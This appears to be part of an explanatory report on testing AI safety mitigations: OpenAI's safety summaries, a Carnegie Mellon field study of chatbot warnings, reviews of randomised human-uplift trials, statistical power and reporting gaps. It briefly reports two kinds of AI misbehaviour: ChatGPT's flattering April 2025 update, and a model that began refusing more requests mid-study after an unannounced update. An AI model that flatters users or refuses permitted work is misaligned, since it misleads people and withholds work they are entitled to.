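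In OpenAI's internal tests across several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant's rate of safe responses rose by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. OpenAI did not publish the starting rates or the number of test conversations. A 50% improvement could be a rise from 20% to 30%, leaving 70% of responses unsafe, or from 60% to 90%, leaving 10% unsafe.

OpenAI also checked whether the summaries made everyday chats worse, and found that users had no meaningful preference between responses with and without them. This is the right comparison, because the summaries are the only intended difference. However, OpenAI didn't report how many people took part or how it assigned the responses. An average over everyday chats would also hide any harm to the few people with a summary, such as someone who had recovered and found ChatGPT oddly cautious.

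*Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026), a field study at Carnegie Mellon University, tested warnings in people's ordinary use of ChatGPT and Claude. The researchers built a browser extension that uses a second AI model to check each reply for problems such as overconfidence, flattery or invented facts. The extension ran silently for a week for 45 frequent users, then showed them its warnings for a week.

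The silent week used a form of counterfactual logging, recording the replies that would have triggered a warning. After a flagged reply, users challenged the chatbot, checked a fact or asked for a source 8.7% of the time in the first week and 10.8% in the second. The researchers compared the two weeks person by person, which accounts for clustering by user, and found no significant difference (p = 0.321).

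Participants' own accounts were more positive, with 44 of the 45 saying the tool made them more aware of possible harms. But they reported looking for alternative viewpoints less often in the week with warnings. Some seem to have treated a reply without a warning as safe, which would be a drawback of the mitigation.

The topics people asked about also changed between the two weeks. The number of conversations about physical health rose from 21 in the first week to 41 in the second, and the extension flagged about 69% of replies in such conversations. The warnings may not have caused this rise, but the rise changed which replies people had to judge, so Elangovan and colleagues caution against attributing the changes in their survey to the tool alone.

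Random assignment would have been easy to add. The extension could have shown warnings to a random half of the users each week, with the same silent logging for the others. With 45 people the results would still have been imprecise, but random assignment would have separated the effect of the warnings from changes in what people asked.

### What reviews say about power and reporting

Two reviews from 2026 examine randomised studies of AI with human participants. Most of these studies measure whether access to AI helps people perform a task, an effect researchers call human uplift. The problems of size and secrecy in these studies are likely to affect trials of mitigations too.

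For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts about 16 studies, 15 of which were randomised trials. The smallest study had fewer than 20 participants, the largest had nearly 5,000, and only three had more than 1,000. The median was 110. A trial of that size, with 55 people in each arm, has 80% power only for an effect at least as large as a fall from 50% to 25%. A subgroup that made up a tenth of its participants would contain 11 people.

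The table shows how many people with explicit signs of suicidal planning each study would contain at OpenAI's estimated rate of 0.15%.

| Study | Participants | Expected number with such signs |
|---|---|---|
| Akbulut and colleagues | 10,101 | 15 |
| Luettgau and colleagues | 2,302 | 3.5 |
| Woebot trial | 160 | excluded by design |
| Median study in Paskov and colleagues | 110 | 0.2 |
| Elangovan and colleagues | 45 | 0.1 |

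Even the largest study would include only about 15 at-risk minors, similar to the number in the invented trial. To study this group, researchers will have to recruit them deliberately or work with a company that has millions of users.

Kelly and colleagues ask researchers to plan for enough power to detect differences between groups, not just an average effect. They also recommend a significance threshold of 0.005 instead of 0.05 for new causal claims, which requires about 70% more participants for the same power. A company would then need about 1,900 at-risk users instead of 1,100 to detect a fall from 8% to 4% in that group. In the UK trial, the confidence interval for the effect of personal information barely excluded zero, so that effect would not meet the stricter threshold.

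Neither the UK trial nor the Woebot trial had a sample size based on a formal power calculation. Luettgau and colleagues based their sample size on similar studies, which is common in a new field but doesn't ensure that a trial can detect a rare harm.

The experts interviewed worried more about other problems. One described a model that began refusing more requests partway through a study because of an unannounced update. Others mentioned control participants who secretly used AI. Paskov and colleagues therefore left statistical estimation out of their framework, so their review contains little about how researchers calculate intervals.

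Reporting was a clear weakness. One expert complained that readers of the model cards companies publish with new models often can't tell whether participants had a day or a week for a task, or even what kind of task it was. Security and commercial secrecy explain some of these gaps, but companies could still publish the number of people in each arm.

Kelly and colleagues propose four levels of openness. At the first, researchers disclose which practices they followed, such as writing down their analysis plan in advance. At the second, they share the materials, and at the third, an independent party checks them. At the fourth, others repeat the analysis or run a new study to see whether the findings hold up. Elangovan and colleagues preregistered their analysis, and the Woebot trial was on a public register before recruitment began. OpenAI's two posts on sensitive conversations include no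 comparable plan.

### Tests that companies keep private

The small number of publications is poor evidence of how much companies test. Researchers did not expect to publish three of the 16 studies covered in the interviews, for commercial or security reasons. Only one of the experts worked at an AI company, despite repeated attempts to recruit more. Paskov and colleagues suspect that limits on disclosure, not a lack of activity, kept the others away.

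OpenAI's A/B test of its flattering ChatGPT update in April 2025 was an internal randomised test. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, users' good ratings outweighed the doubts of some testers, who thought the model seemed slightly "off". OpenAI discussed the test publicly after the launch went wrong. Similar tests of successful updates may never become public, so the known examples are not representative.

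One expert Paskov and colleagues interviewed regards phased launches as a missed opportunity. Companies often can't give everybody a new feature at once, so they could work with academics to measure its effects during the launch. If accounts get the feature in random order, those still waiting form a proper control arm at little extra cost, whereas countries that get it at different times may differ in many other ways.

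Safety summaries would suit such a launch. OpenAI could write the summaries first, then let ChatGPT use them for a random half of the people who have one. Everyone with a summary would belong to a baseline subgroup of users with earlier signs of danger, and OpenAI could apply Neyman's formula to that subgroup directly. OpenAI would have to justify withholding the new protection from the other half for a few weeks.
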